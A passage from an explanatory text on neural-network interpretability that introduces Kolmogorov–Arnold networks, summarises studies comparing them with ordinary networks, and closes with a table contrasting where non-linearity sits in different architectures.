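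Size could also explain why feed-forward layers seem harder to interpret than attention, since they have about twice as many weights in the standard design. The comparison therefore does not show that activation functions obscure more than softmax does. The table of fractions shows how much attention each token gets, but not why. Newer tools have also partly reversed the order of difficulty, since circuit tracing at first explained feed-forward features but not attention patterns.

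### Learned curves on the connections

Liu and colleagues propose a replacement for ordinary feed-forward layers, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network or KAN. Each connection applies its own learned curve instead of multiplying by a weight, and the units only add:

output j = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ).

With one layer, this is an additive model. Inputs interact only when a second layer applies curves to the sums.

The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved that any continuous function of several inputs, on a bounded region, can be built from addition and functions of one input. These one-input functions may be too jagged for a network to learn, so Liu and colleagues use splines and allow more layers than the theorem requires.

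They trained a small KAN to multiply two numbers and removed the connections it did not need. The remaining curves were straight lines and parabolas, which computed

2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²).

For 3 and 4, this gives 49 − 25 = 24, twice the product. Another KAN learned to divide by subtracting logarithms. In these networks, a reader needs to see the non-linear parts, because recognising their curves reveals the method.

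The method is not always this easy to recognise. Liu and colleagues designed a five-layer KAN for the formula that combines velocities in special relativity, but training produced a two-layer one. Its solution matched a known trick, in which physicists convert velocities to quantities called rapidities and add them. Someone unfamiliar with the trick might have been puzzled, and Liu and colleagues note that such compact solutions can make interpretation harder.

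Liu and colleagues also reported that KANs were more accurate than ordinary networks on small scientific tasks, but this advantage seems narrow. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, compared the two designs with equal numbers of parameters. KANs did better on seven of eight formula-fitting tasks, but consistently worse on eight image datasets. When ordinary networks used splines as their activation functions, they matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas. The splines therefore explain the advantage better than their position on the connections does. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that careful comparisons of networks that solve equations from physics often contradict each other.

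Alves and Vicente tested the claim about interpretability in a language model with about 10 million parameters. They could plot all 884,736 curves in its feed-forward layers, but looking at each for ten seconds would take over 100 days without a break. They could also remove a quarter of the curves with little loss, but an ordinary network tolerated similar cuts.

They also measured how far each curve departs from a straight line, with zero meaning no departure. The median was 0.281 for the KAN and 0.268 for comparable paths through an ordinary network, so the KAN was at least as non-linear. Its advantage is that researchers can plot, edit or remove each curve as an exact, separate part of the network, whereas the paths through an ordinary network are only a way of probing it.

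This advantage has limits. Simple formulas fitted 93.3% of the most active curves when each spline had two intervals, but only 18.7% when it had five, although the model performed about equally well in both cases. In deeper layers, a curve's input is a sum of earlier curves, and a clear graph of the curve does not show what that sum represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes KANs as more interpretable by design but notes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated them at the scale of large language models.

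### Where the non-linearity sits

Nobody has compared all these designs on the same task at the same size, so the table does not rank them.

| Design | Where the non-linearity sits | What it acts on | What helps explanation | What hinders explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | activation function in each unit | a weighted sum of the whole previous layer | an exact formula for each input, with ReLU | almost any inputs can interact |
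| Convolutional | activation function and max-pooling | weighted sums of small patches, then neighbouring values | few distinct weights, and features that can be shown as images | patches combine over many layers, and units can mix features |
| Recurrent | activation function inside the loop | the new input and the network's own earlier output | the same weights at every step, and linear rules near fixed points | long chains of steps, and fixed points that a search may miss |
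| Recurrent, linear in the state | between the recurrent layers, and in multipliers that depend on the input | the output of the recurrence, and the old state | separate contributions from each input, if the multipliers are constant | interactions through the multipliers |
| Transformer: attention | softmax and products | scores for pairs of words, and the information they carry | a visible table of fractions, and a weighted sum once they are fixed | words compete for attention, and the fractions do not show why |
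| Transformer: feed-forward layers | activation function in each unit | weighted sums of one word's numbers | substitute features that are rarely active | many units, each often responding to unrelated things |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold | a learned curve on each connection | one number at a time | every curve can be plotted and edited | a huge number of curves, and unclear inputs in deeper layers |
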